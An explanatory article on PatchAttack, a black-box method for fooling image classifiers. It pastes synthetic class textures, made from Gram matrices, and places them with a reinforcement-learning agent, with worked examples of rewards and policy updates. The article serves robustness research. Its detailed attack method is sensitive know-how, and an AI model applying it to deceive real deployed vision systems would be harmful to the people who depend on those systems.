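# Black-box patch attacks that use reinforcement learning to choose textures and positions

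## What is a black-box patch attack, and why use textures and a learning agent?

A black-box patch attack makes an image classifier misclassify a picture by covering a small part of it. The attacker never sees inside the classifier, so they find a covering that works by repeatedly altering the picture and checking the classifier's output. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) brought two ideas to this kind of attack. It filled the patches with synthetic textures typical of a chosen class of object, and it used a small neural network that learns from the classifier's outputs to choose the textures and positions. Researchers publish such attacks to find out how robust classifiers are, and PatchAttack's direct predecessor was a tool for measuring this robustness.

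### Classifiers, scores and patches

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and returns one number for each class it can recognize. ImageNet, the photo collection used in most experiments of this kind, has 1,000 classes, such as goldfinch and lampshade. The classifier's last step, the softmax, scales the numbers so that they are positive and add up to one. These scaled numbers are the confidence scores, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Since the scores always add up to one, lowering the score of one class raises the combined score of the others by the same amount.

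An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, usually while a person would still get it right. Most early work altered every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A patch attack changes only the pixels inside a small region, but it can set them to any value, so the patch is easy to see.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the classifier VGG16 returned "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed sticker of their computed patch on the table, VGG16 returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. They believe this happens because a training photograph may show several things but carries only one label, so a network learns to pick out the most salient item, and a computed patch can be more salient than any real object. They did not test this explanation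 directly, but it is consistent with their finding that a picture of a real toaster, pasted into photographs in the same way, worked much less well than the computed patch.

To compute the patch, Brown and colleagues needed white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the networks they attacked. This let them calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the toaster score. Such a patch is much less effective on a network that wasn't used to make it. Yang and colleagues point out that patches computed on four networks did not reliably fool a fifth when the patches covered less than 10% of the picture.

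### Black-box access and the price of a query

In the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the gradients of the model under attack, called the victim model. The taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an attacker who has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and read the predictions. One submitted image and the model's answer to it make up a query.

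Queries can cost money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites a commercial image-screening service that charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after a free allowance, so an attack of a million queries would cost about $2,400. Before that paper, targeted black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers needed millions of queries. Operators also limit how fast one customer can submit images, and *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017) adds the risk that submitting many near-identical images exposes the attacker. NIST considers reducing the number of queries the main challenge in the black-box setting.

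The information returned by each query matters just as much. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the confidence scores; in a decision-based attack, only the top label. Ilyas and colleagues measured how much the scores help, using faint changes to the whole image rather than patches. With scores, their attack produced the class they wanted on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. If a change lowers the true class's score from 90% to 85%, the top label stays the same, but an attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped. PatchAttack is score-based and depends on this feedback.

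Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim predicts any wrong class, which on ImageNet can be any of 999 out of 1,000. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim predicts the one wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. Before any attack, the classifiers in Yang and colleagues' experiments predicted the chosen wrong class on at most 0.1% of the images.

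### Gray rectangles placed by a random walk

*Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) introduced the predecessor of PatchAttack. It studied how well classifiers handle changes that should not affect the answer, such as a shifted viewpoint or an object in the way. In one test, Fawzi and Frossard laid three blank rectangles over photographs of faces and searched for placements that made VGG-Face, a face-recognition network, misidentify the person. Yang and colleagues adopted this procedure as their baseline and called it the Hastings Patch Attack (HPA), after its sampling method, Metropolis-Hastings.

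1. Start with three rectangles in random places. Two opposite corners fix a rectangle, so twelve numbers describe the whole arrangement. Set every pixel inside the rectangles to zero, which in Yang and colleagues' version, where the image is normalised, comes out as gray.
2. Submit the picture and read the score of the true class. The arrangement earns a value: one minus that score, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the rectangles cover more of the picture.
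3. Propose a new arrangement by nudging all twelve numbers at random. Fawzi and Frossard drew the nudges from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.
4. Submit the proposal, work out its value, and divide it by the value of the current arrangement. If the ratio is one or more, accept the proposal. If it is less than one, accept with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay put.
5. Go back to step 3. Fawzi and Frossard ran 1,000 rounds and kept the arrangements that had changed the label.

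In symbols, let $\theta$ be the current arrangement, $\theta'$ the proposal, $p(\theta)$ the victim's score for the true class under arrangement $\theta$, and $O(\theta)$ the number of covered pixels. The probability of acceptance is then

$$p_{\text{accept}} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\left(1-p(\theta')\right)\,e^{-O(\theta')/\sigma^2}}{\left(1-p(\theta)\right)\,e^{-O(\theta)/\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how lightly the procedure penalises covered area. Suppose the true class has a score of 80% now and would have 60% under the proposal, with the same area covered. The ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.2, so the walk moves for certain. A step in the opposite direction has a ratio of one half, and the walk takes it half of the time.

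The walk sometimes accepts a worse arrangement because otherwise it would get stuck at the first placement that every small nudge makes worse. Fawzi and Frossard also chose this rule because, in the long run, it makes the walk visit each arrangement in proportion to its value, which yields a map of the classifier's weak spots. They noticed, for example, that a fairly small box over the nose often changed the name the classifier gave, and inferred that the nose is an important feature for the network.

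(One constant in the paper is puzzling. Fawzi and Frossard give $\sigma$ as 2,000, and on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for such networks, covering every single pixel would then lower the area factor by only about 1%. They may have meant $\sigma^2 = 2{,}000$, which would fit the small boxes in their pictures better.)

An attacker needs only one arrangement that works, not a map, and the random walk is a wasteful way to find it. It uses the scores to decide which nudges to accept, but it draws every nudge from the same bell curve, whatever earlier queries have revealed about which parts of the picture matter. In Yang and colleagues' tests, HPA used its full allowance of queries on every image and covered far more of the picture than their own methods did.

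### What a plain rectangle cannot supply

Covering up objects suits an untargeted attack well, because the attack succeeds if the classifier chooses any wrong class. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an experiment that slid a gray square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered the object, the probability of the correct class fell sharply, and the total probability of the other classes rose by the same amount.

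A targeted attacker needs the network to output a particular class. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on methods for locating the image regions behind a network's output, contains a similar experiment on a picture with both a cat and a dog. Masks over some regions lowered the score for "tiger cat", while masks over others raised it, probably because they hid evidence for a competing class. So a plain rectangle can promote a class, but only by hiding evidence for its rivals. That helps little if nothing in the picture supports the class, as when the target is "lionfish" and the picture is a photograph of a street. Yang and colleagues also note that single-colour patches remove information and add none.

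I̶n̶ practice the claim holds for a few large blocks and fails for rectangles in general.

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) scattered many thin single-colour bars over a picture, covering a nominal 1% or 2% of its area. Within 10,000 rounds of queries, this made the network predict a randomly assigned target class on 32% to 80% of images, depending on the network and the area covered. The bars for targeted attacks were six pixels long and one or two wide, so it would take more than eighty of them to cover the nominal area of a 224 by 224 pixel image. That many small bars form edges and patterns, in effect a crude texture, which is probably why they can do what three big blocks cannot.

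Networks trained on ImageNet have a known bias towards texture over shape, so a patch with the right surface pattern is a promising way to push them towards a class. But a square patch over 4% of a 224-by-224 image has about 2,000 pixels and therefore about 6,000 colour values, far too many to tune one query at a time. Yang and colleagues instead computed a texture dictionary before the attack, with 30 synthetic texture images for each ImageNet class, without querying the victim model. Once the attacker has picked the target class, five numbers define a patch: two for its position in the picture, one for the texture image, and two for where to cut it from that image.

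### An agent that learns where to paste

Five numbers per patch still allow a great many combinations, so PatchAttack uses a learning agent to search them. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts, receives feedback and adjusts its behaviour to earn better feedback. In PatchAttack the agent is a small neural network, and its surroundings are the photograph and the victim model. An action is one choice, such as the horizontal position of a patch. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent's choices turned out, and in a targeted attack it rises with the victim's score for the target class. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over the possible actions in each situation. At first the policy may spread its probability over the whole picture. The learning rule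 then shifts probability towards choices that earn high rewards, which HPA has no way of doing. For example, if patches near the left edge keep earning high rewards, later trials concentrate there.

Yang and colleagues built two attacks on this scheme. In the Monochrome Patch Attack (MPA), the agent places single-colour rectangles, much as HPA does. In the Texture-based Patch Attack (TPA), it places square patches from the texture dictionary. Their own illustration of TPA has "lionfish" as the target class. For a photograph of something else, one round goes like this:

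1. The agent draws a position in the photograph from its policy.
2. It draws one of the 30 lionfish textures.
3. It draws a position within that texture image, which fixes the square to cut out.
4. The attack program pastes the square onto the photograph.
5. The program submits the altered photograph to the victim, at the price of one query.
6. The victim returns its scores, the program turns the lionfish score into a reward, and the learning rule adjusts the policy.

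The rounds continue until the victim model classifies the image as "lionfish" or the attack reaches its limits. The agent learns on the same photograph it is attacking, so there is no separate training phase, and queries used on poor early placements count towards the attack's total. If one patch is not enough, it stays in place and a new agent learns where to add the next.

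## How is the texture dictionary made?

Yang and colleagues used VGG19, an older classifier that anyone can download, to make the texture dictionary's 30,000 images from ImageNet's training photographs. VGG19 serves as a surrogate model, which the attacker owns and uses to compute patterns that may also fool the victim. For each class, the researchers hid everything in the photographs except the object, converted what remained into numerical descriptions of texture, sorted these descriptions into 30 groups, and generated one new image per group.

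### Describing a texture with a Gram matrix

VGG19 passes a picture through 16 convolutional layers, arranged in five blocks. Each layer applies a set of filters, or channels, at every position in the picture. A channel gives a high number wherever its pattern occurs, which may be an edge or a colour in an early layer and something like scales or fur in a later one. A channel's feature map is the grid of numbers it produces.

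A Gram matrix is a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active together. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced it as a description of texture. If $F_{ik}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$, the entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

So at each position you multiply the two activations, and then you add up the products over the whole picture. (Some versions take the average instead of the sum, as *Dynamic Texture Synthesis by Incorporating Long-range Spatial and Temporal Correlations* (2021) does in its account of the method.)

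Take a layer with only two channels, one for stripes and one for yellow, and a picture with only four positions. If the picture has yellow stripes, the stripe channel might give (2, 0, 2, 0) and the yellow channel (1, 0, 1, 0). Stripes paired with stripes give 4 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8, stripes paired with yellow give 4, and yellow paired with yellow gives 2:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

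If the yellow moves into the gaps between the stripes, the yellow channel becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). The picture has as much stripe and as much yellow as before, but the two never overlap, so the 4s drop to 0. The matrix is therefore different for yellow stripes and for stripes with yellow between them.

Moving both yellow stripes in the first picture to the right gives (0, 0, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 1), but the matrix doesn't change. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so any rearrangement that moves all the channels together leaves the matrix the same. Gatys and colleagues wanted this property because a texture is by definition the same kind of thing all over, so its description shouldn't depend on where in the picture each piece lies.

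The matrix preserves local structure because a channel in a deep layer responds to a sizeable piece of the picture at once. When Gatys and colleagues generated new images to match the matrix of the first layer alone, they got little more than noise. When they matched the matrices of all layers up to the end of the fourth block, the results were almost indistinguishable from the original textures. When they applied the method to an ordinary ImageNet photograph, it preserved small fragments but scrambled the layout.

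Gram matrices discard all information about position but keep almost everything needed to identify the class, which is what matters to an attacker. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the Gram matrices from the end of VGG19's fifth block. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the full network. This figure doesn't carry over directly to PatchAttack, which uses shallower layers, because Gatys and colleagues found that the class is easier to identify from deeper layers.

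PatchAttack takes the second layer of each of the first four blocks. These layers have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, so their matrices have

$$64^2 + 128^2 + 256^2 + 512^2 = 348{,}160$$

entries, which Yang and colleagues string together into one long vector per photograph. By the same arithmetic, three quarters of the entries come from the fourth block. The entry for stripes and yellow equals the entry for yellow and stripes, so only 174,560 of the numbers are distinct, but that is still more than the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224 picture. The description is probably far larger than it needs to be. Gatys and colleagues cut theirs from about 852,000 distinct numbers to about 177,000 with hardly any loss of quality, and then to about 10,000 with little effect on how the textures looked.

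The choice of network seems to matter more than the count. The formula can be used with any convolutional network, and *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) applies it to several. But when Gatys and colleagues replaced VGG19 with a network close to the older AlexNet, the textures got worse and showed a visible grid. The method failed altogether when they used VGG's architecture with random weights.

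### Hiding everything but the object

A photograph of a lionfish also shows water, coral and perhaps a diver, and a Gram matrix of the whole photograph would mix in their textures. Before computing the matrices, Yang and colleagues therefore masked out the regions that mattered little to VGG19's classification. They located these regions with *Grad-CAM*, which produces a heat map for a class. Let $A^k$ be the feature map of channel $k$ in a late layer, $y$ the score of the class before the softmax, and $Z$ the number of positions. Then

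$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how much the class score would rise, on average over all positions, if channel $k$ were a little more active. The heat map $L$ is the sum of the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, with negative totals set to zero because they probably indicate some other class.

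The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the last convolutional layer of a VGG network, so each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Yang and colleagues scaled the map's values to run from 0 to 1 and kept only the regions above 0.8.

This cut is much stricter than the one in the *Grad-CAM* paper, which used a threshold of 15% of the maximum to draw a box around a whole object. If the heat in a round hot spot fell evenly from the centre to zero at the rim, a threshold of 0.15 would keep 72% of the area, and a threshold of 0.8 would keep 4%. Real heat maps are less regular, but the dictionary probably describes the most telling part of each object, such as the striped spines of the lionfish, rather than the whole object.

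Yang and colleagues expected the masks to make the textures more meaningful and more likely to work on other networks. This is plausible, but they report no dictionary made without masks to show how much masking contributes. Masking may also cause the next step to sort photographs partly by the size of the unmasked region. A Gram matrix sums over positions, so a photograph with a large unmasked region gets larger entries than one with a small region of the same texture, and Yang and colleagues mention no correction for this.

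### From 1,300 photographs to 30 textures

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs, or roughly 1,300 per class. Yang and colleagues reduced each class to 30 descriptions with k-means, a standard method for finding groups in data. The method starts with 30 provisional centres, assigns each photograph's vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats until the centres settle. Each group contains about 43 photographs on average.

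The grouping is a compromise. A single average for "lampshade" would blend pleated cloth, stained glass and plain paper into something that resembles none of them, but individual photographs have accidental features that a different classifier may ignore. Yang and colleagues chose 30 groups to get textures that generalize while keeping some variety, but they tested no other number. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) remark in *Back in Black*, a survey of black-box attacks, that the best number will vary with the dataset and the application.

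Each Gram matrix is a sum over positions, so adding the matrices of 43 photographs gives the matrix of one collage with all 43 side by side, apart from small effects at the seams. Dividing by 43 to get the average scales it back to the size of a single picture. Each centre therefore describes the texture of a collage of similar objects.

A centre is still only a list of numbers, and the attack needs pixels. To get them, Yang and colleagues begin with an image of random noise, compute its Gram matrices, and measure the squared difference from the centre:

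$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{texture}} = \lambda\left(\bar{G} - G_t\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{G}$ is the centre, $G_t$ is the description of the current image, and $\lambda$ is a constant set to a million. The attacker has full access to VGG19, so they can follow the gradient to reduce the difference. They took 10,000 steps per image with Adam, a common rule for choosing the size of each step, at a starting rate of 0.01. Like Gatys and colleagues, they changed how VGG19 shrinks its feature maps, taking the average of four neighbouring values instead of the highest. Gatys and colleagues had found that this gives slightly cleaner images.

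Making 30,000 images at 10,000 steps each takes 300 million steps, and each step requires a forward and backward pass through most of VGG19. If a machine ran 100 steps a second, a speed assumed only for scale, this would take about 35 days. However, none of these steps queries the victim model, and the same dictionary can be reused for every photograph and every victim model with the same classes. An attacker who only targets the class "lionfish" needs 30 textures and 300,000 steps, which would take under an hour at the same speed.

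### Cutting patches from a texture

The synthesis matches only sums over the whole image, so it doesn't tie motifs to particular places. Motifs typical of the class recur throughout the texture, and a square cut from almost anywhere contains some of them. A photograph of a lionfish would be a much less convenient source, because many squares cut from it would show only water.

Some places to cut from are still better than others, because the synthesis constrains the image only as a whole and a particular square can turn out bland. The patch may also be too small to show a whole motif. A channel in the deepest layer that PatchAttack uses responds to a region 84 pixels wide (calculated from the filter sizes), whereas a patch covering 4% of a 224-by-224 picture is only about 45 pixels wide. A patch of that size can hold scales or stripes but will cut through any larger motif, which is one reason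 to let the agent choose where to cut as well as which texture to use.

Gatys and colleagues also found that their texture statistics, which are meant to discard position, keep some information about it. One of their source images had a yellow box near the bottom left corner, and the box appeared near the same corner in the generated textures. They traced this to channels, from the third block of VGG19 onwards, that are active only along the edges of the image, perhaps because the network pads its inputs with zeros. PatchAttack uses layers from that part of the network, so its textures may differ somewhat between centre and border. Gatys and colleagues also had failures with very regular man-made structures such as brick walls, so classes whose look depends on a strict pattern may get poorer textures.

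### A dictionary of white-box patches for comparison

An attacker with full access to VGG19 could use the white-box method of Brown and colleagues to compute patches that directly maximize VGG19's score for each class, instead of using textures. Yang and colleagues built a dictionary of such patches for all 1,000 classes and tested them on five networks by pasting them onto 1,000 images. Each patch covered 8.95% of the image.

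| Network | Target class predicted, with patch | Correct class predicted, without patch | Correct class predicted, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 98.2% | not reported | 0.2% |
| ResNet50 | 0.0% | 72.8% | 62.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 1.7% | 74.1% | 57.8% |
| ResNeXt50 | 0.1% | 76.2% | 65.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.1% | 68.8% | 56.0% |

The patches nearly always produced the target class on VGG19 but almost never did on the other four networks. Of those four, only DenseNet121 predicted the target class at a rate more than 0.1 points higher than without a patch. Accuracy on the four networks fell by 10 to 16 points, but any object covering 9% of the picture might have caused some of that drop.

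Yang and colleagues conclude that white-box patches overfit to the network that produced them, and that this shows the superiority of their texture dictionary. The table supports the first conclusion well, but the second depends on a comparison with TPA, which reached a success rate of at least 99.7% on the same four networks with about 10% of the picture covered. TPA used an agent that tried textures and positions, with an average of more than 8,000 queries per image, while the paper describes no search for the white-box patches. A search greatly raises the chance of success, even with weak material. If every paste had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 8,000 attempts would almost certainly include one. Real attempts on one photograph are not independent, but the success rate of a search is still a different quantity from the success rate of a single paste. Yang and colleagues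 don't report either of the fair comparisons, which would be to use white-box patches with an agent or to paste textures once at random.

*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces DevoPatch, which copies a rectangle from a photograph of the target class onto the picture and adjusts its corners, using only the victim's top label. Chen, Li and colleagues also computed a white-box patch in the same rectangle and tested both kinds of patch on networks that weren't used in the search. The white-box patches produced the target class on at most 0.2% of the images, compared with 10% to 20% for the photographic patches. This is decent evidence that natural content of a class carries over between networks better than computed patterns do, but it isn't direct evidence about textures, because the rectangles covered about a quarter of the picture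 and could show a recognizable object.

Textures computed with VGG19 evidently work against networks built quite differently. Yang and colleagues deliberately left VGG networks out of their main tests, and Chen and colleagues also ran TPA against ViT-B and Mixer-B, two classifiers that are not convolutional networks. Using only the top label, TPA produced the target class on 72% of images for ViT-B and 91% for Mixer-B, with about a quarter of the picture covered. The single-colour attacks HPA and MPA reached at most 2.2% under the same conditions. My guess is that the textures transfer because the synthesis isn't optimised to raise a class score in VGG19, so they depend less on that network's peculiarities.

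### Does the attacker need the victim's training data?

The dictionary is made from the same photographs used to train the victim models. Chen and colleagues object that, in practice, an attacker cannot obtain the whole training set of a black-box model. If the textures work because they reproduce quirks of those photographs, PatchAttack's results overstate what an attacker without access to them could do.

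One possible reply is that the method doesn't need any of the training set. To make a model predict "lionfish", an attacker needs a surrogate model and enough photographs of lionfish to form 30 groups, and public ones are easy to find. Mahmood and Rathbun also allow for textures from an outside source, although in their account an attacker who generates the textures starts with a network trained on the target dataset. The reply is weaker for a private system with unusual classes, such as defects in one factory's products, because there may be no public photographs or suitable public surrogate.

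Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, though with DevoPatch and not with the texture dictionary. They collected 100 images from the Internet, used them as the source of the patches, and compared them with images from ImageNet. Both sources gave 100% success on all three networks, but that figure means little, because DevoPatch starts from a large rectangle that already produces the target class and then shrinks it. The area that remains is more informative:

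| Network | Patch area, ImageNet images | Patch area, Internet images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 24.1% | 25.6% |
| ViT-B | 29.8% | 26.3% |
| Mixer-B | 25.7% | 25.4% |

In these targeted attacks, the Internet images needed a slightly larger patch on one network and a smaller one on the other two, so there is no sign that patches from ImageNet had an advantage. This favours the reply to the objection, but it may not apply to synthetic textures, which can't keep the shape of an object as a piece of photograph can. A direct test would rebuild the dictionary from Internet photographs, ideally with a surrogate trained on other data as well, and repeat the attack on the same victims.

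## How does the agent learn where to paste and which texture to use?

Early patch attacks put the patch in a fixed corner or over the centre of the object. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) points out that this implicitly assumes position hardly matters. In PatchAttack, the agent learns the position, among other things, by splitting each placement into a short series of choices.

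### A rectangle as a series of choices

In MPA, the attack with single-colour patches, the agent takes four actions to place a rectangle, two for each of two opposite corners. In the colour version, three more actions set the amounts of red, green and blue. One agent places all the rectangles, so an attack with three rectangles takes 12 actions, or 21 with colour.

The agent consists of an LSTM followed by a fully connected layer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) works through a series one step at a time and carries a memory of the earlier steps forward. At each step, the fully connected layer turns this memory into a probability for every possible action. The attack program draws one action at random according to these probabilities and records how probable it was. The probability of a whole series of $T$ actions is the product of the probabilities at each step:

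$$P(a_1,\dots,a_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

Choosing the corners' coordinates one at a time keeps the agent small. If a corner can lie on any pixel of a 224-by-224 picture, there are $224^4$, or about 2.5 billion, ways to choose two corners, and a network that assigned a probability to each would need that many outputs. Choosing the four coordinates in separate steps, with 224 options each, requires only 896 outputs.

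The agent needs a memory, though, because its later choices must depend on its earlier ones. If the second corner is in column 60, a first corner in column 40 makes the rectangle about 20 pixels wide, while a first corner in column 200 makes it about 140 pixels wide. An agent that chose the second corner without regard to the first would have little control over the rectangle's size.

In Yang and colleagues' formula, the probabilities also depend on the photograph and the victim model. Neither changes during an attack, so the agent doesn't strictly need the photograph as an input. It can learn what matters about it from the rewards.

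### What the agent gets rewarded for

The agent receives no feedback on individual actions, only a single reward for the whole series. Let $y$ be the victim's score for the true class, $y'$ its score for the target class, and $A$ the number of covered pixels. The reward in MPA is

$$r = \begin{cases} \ln y' - A/\sigma^2 & \text{for a targeted attack} \\ \ln(1-y) - A/\sigma^2 & \text{for an untargeted attack} \end{cases}$$

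The untargeted reward is the logarithm of the value that HPA assigns to an arrangement, $(1-y)\,e^{-A/\sigma^2}$. The two attacks therefore rank arrangements of gray rectangles in the same order, and differ only in how they search for good ones.

The constant $\sigma$ sets the trade-off between confusion and area. Doubling $1-y$ adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the reward, which outweighs the penalty for covering up to $0.69\,\sigma^2$ extra pixels. Yang and colleagues don't give their value of $\sigma$, but if $\sigma^2$ were 2,000, that would be about 1,390 pixels, or 2.8% of the picture. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to continue after it has fooled the victim, because a smaller rectangle that still works earns a higher reward.

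The logarithm matters most in targeted attacks, where the target class may start with a score of 0.0001. A placement that raises this score tenfold, to 0.001, gains only 0.0009 on a plain scale, while a step from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 0.1. On the logarithmic scale, the first gain is 2.3 and the second is 0.18. The agent can therefore learn from improvements long before the target class is close to ranking first.

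The untargeted reward depends only on the true class's score, so it is an imperfect guide to whether the attack has succeeded. If that score is above 50%, the model still predicts the true class. At 40%, the attack succeeds if another class has 45%, but fails if three other classes have 20% each. The attack therefore has to check the predicted label as well as the reward.

Mahmood and Rathbun restate the untargeted reward as $\ln(y'-y)$, where $y$ is the score of the true class and $y'$ is the score of some other class. This formula can't guide the search, because it gives a real number only after the attack has succeeded. As long as the victim classifies the picture correctly, $y$ is larger than $y'$, and a negative number has no real logarithm. With 90% for the true class and 5% for a rival, the reward would be the logarithm of −0.85. The original $\ln(1-y)$ is defined for every score below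 100%.

### Turning rewards into a better policy

The agent is trained with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -r\,\ln P$$

where $P$ is the probability that the agent gave to the series it drew. Lowering this loss makes the series more likely if $r$ is positive and less likely if $r$ is negative, with a stronger push for a larger $r$. This is REINFORCE, a learning rule from 1992.

The rule needs no access to the victim's gradients, which is what makes it usable in a black-box attack. The attacker wants to raise the average reward $\sum_a P(a)\,r(a)$ over all possible series $a$. The rewards come from the victim and don't depend on the agent's weights, so a change in the weights affects only the probabilities. The slope of $P$ equals $P$ times the slope of $\ln P$, which gives

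$$\nabla \sum_a P(a)\,r(a) = \sum_a P(a)\,r(a)\,\nabla \ln P(a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over series drawn from the agent's own policy. The program can estimate it by drawing a few series, submitting the resulting pictures to the victim, and multiplying each reward by the slope of $\ln P$. It computes this slope inside the agent, so it needs only the scores from the victim.

All the actions in the series share one reward, $r$. Since $\ln P$ is the sum of the logarithms for the individual steps, the rule multiplies each step's term by the same $r$. If a patch is in an excellent position but has the wrong texture, the rule penalises both choices. Only many trials correct this, because a good position gets a higher reward than a bad one when averaged over the textures paired with it.

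### One update with numbers

Suppose the agent tries three placements in an untargeted attack with patches of fixed size, so that there is no area penalty. The victim's score for the true class is 0.9 with the first, 0.7 with the second and 0.4 with the third. The rewards are

$$\ln 0.1 = -2.30, \qquad \ln 0.3 = -1.20, \qquad \ln 0.6 = -0.51$$

All three are negative because a score lies between zero and one, so its logarithm can't be positive, and an area penalty lowers the reward further. Applying the rule directly would push the agent away from every placement it tried, including the best one.

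Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline from the rewards. If the baseline is the average of the three rewards, −1.34, the adjusted rewards are −0.96, +0.14 and +0.83. The rule then discourages the first placement, slightly encourages the second and encourages the third more strongly.

To see the effect on the policy, consider only the choice of column. Suppose there are 180 possible columns, each starting with the same probability, and the three placements used different columns. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, write the update with a baseline $b$ as a step along $(r-b)\,\nabla\ln P$, averaged here over $N$ trials. If each column $j$ has an adjustable number $\theta_j$, which a softmax turns into the probability $p_j$, the step is

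$$\Delta\theta_j = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-b)\left(\mathbb{1}[j=a_i]-p_j\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the column used in trial $i$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the bracket contains a 1 only if column $j$ is the one that trial used. With $N=3$ and $\alpha=1$, the third column without a baseline gets a step of (−0.51 + 4.02/180)/3, or −0.16, which lowers its probability by about 15%. The full result is:

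| Column | True-class score | Reward | Change in probability, no baseline | Reward minus baseline | Change in probability, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0.9 | −2.30 | −53% | −0.96 | −28% |
| Second trial | 0.7 | −1.20 | −33% | +0.14 | +5% |
| Third trial | 0.4 | −0.51 | −15% | +0.83 | +32% |
| Each of the 177 others | untried | none | +0.6% | none | −0.05% |

(The percentages are relative to each column's starting probability of 1/180. A real update changes the weights of the LSTM and the fully connected layer rather than these numbers directly. The three trials, the step size and the use of the average as baseline are assumptions, since Yang and colleagues don't give the number of trials per update.)

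Without a baseline, the agent can still learn by elimination, because it penalises bad columns more than good ones. Over a very large number of trials, updates with and without a baseline move the policy in the same direction on average. But an attacker who needs to limit queries can't run that many trials. After this update, the agent without a baseline is more likely to try any given untested column than the best one it has found.

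Even with the baseline, learning starts slowly. The probability of the best column has risen from 0.56% to 0.73%, and at three trials per update the agent would sample it again only about once in 46 updates, so the attack is close to random guessing at first. Learning speeds up once the agent samples a promising choice often enough for the increases in its probability to compound.

### How a baseline can make the agent settle too early

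A baseline is usually used to reduce noise in the updates, but Chung and colleagues found that its height also affects how quickly an agent settles on an action. A low baseline makes most adjusted rewards positive, so the rule reinforces whatever the agent happened to try, while a high one makes most of them negative, so the agent keeps trying other actions.

Chung and colleagues demonstrated this with three actions that had fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines that produced equally noisy updates, one above and one below the baseline that minimises noise. In 15 runs with the higher one, the agent always settled on the best action, though sometimes slowly. With the lower one, it settled quickly, and in some runs it got stuck on the action with a reward of 0.7. These runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant of the rule that rescales the steps, but they saw similar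 behaviour with the plain version. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) cites such findings as a sign that the effect on commitment may matter more than the reduction in noise.

Leaving out the baseline in PatchAttack is the same as setting it to zero, which is higher than any reward the agent can earn. The agent would learn slowly but be unlikely to get stuck. Subtracting the average reward speeds up learning but brings some risk of settling on a mediocre placement. The second column in the table gained 5% merely because it did better than the average of three trials, and it could gain much more if chance kept pairing it with worse choices. It is hard to say how often this happens in real attacks, because Yang and colleagues report no runs with different baselines.

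### Five choices for a textured patch

TPA uses the same learning rule with a different series of actions. For each patch, the agent draws five numbers in a fixed order: two for the position in the photograph, one for the texture and two for the cut.

The attacker fixes the size of the patch beforehand, so an area penalty would be the same for every placement. The reward omits it and is $\ln y'$ for a targeted attack and $\ln(1-y)$ for an untargeted one. Memory is as useful here as in MPA, because the best texture may depend on what surrounds the patch, and the best place to cut depends on the texture.

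The number of possible choices for one patch is large. A 4% patch, about 45 pixels wide, fits into a 224-by-224 picture at 180 horizontal and 180 vertical positions. Yang and colleagues don't state the size of their texture images. If these are also 224 by 224, there are just as many places to cut from, and the total is

$$180^2 \times 30 \times 180^2 \approx 31.5\text{ billion}$$

With five steps, the agent needs only 750 outputs (four times 180, plus 30) to cover all of the roughly 31.5 billion possible combinations. But even if it used a targeted attack's full limit of 50,000 queries on a single patch, it could try no more than one in 630,000 of them.

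The task is easier than this figure suggests. Moving a patch by one pixel usually changes little, so a much coarser search would probably work. Steps of eight pixels give 23 positions in each direction, which leaves about 8.4 million combinations. The attacker also needs only a combination that works, not the best one, and there may be a great many.

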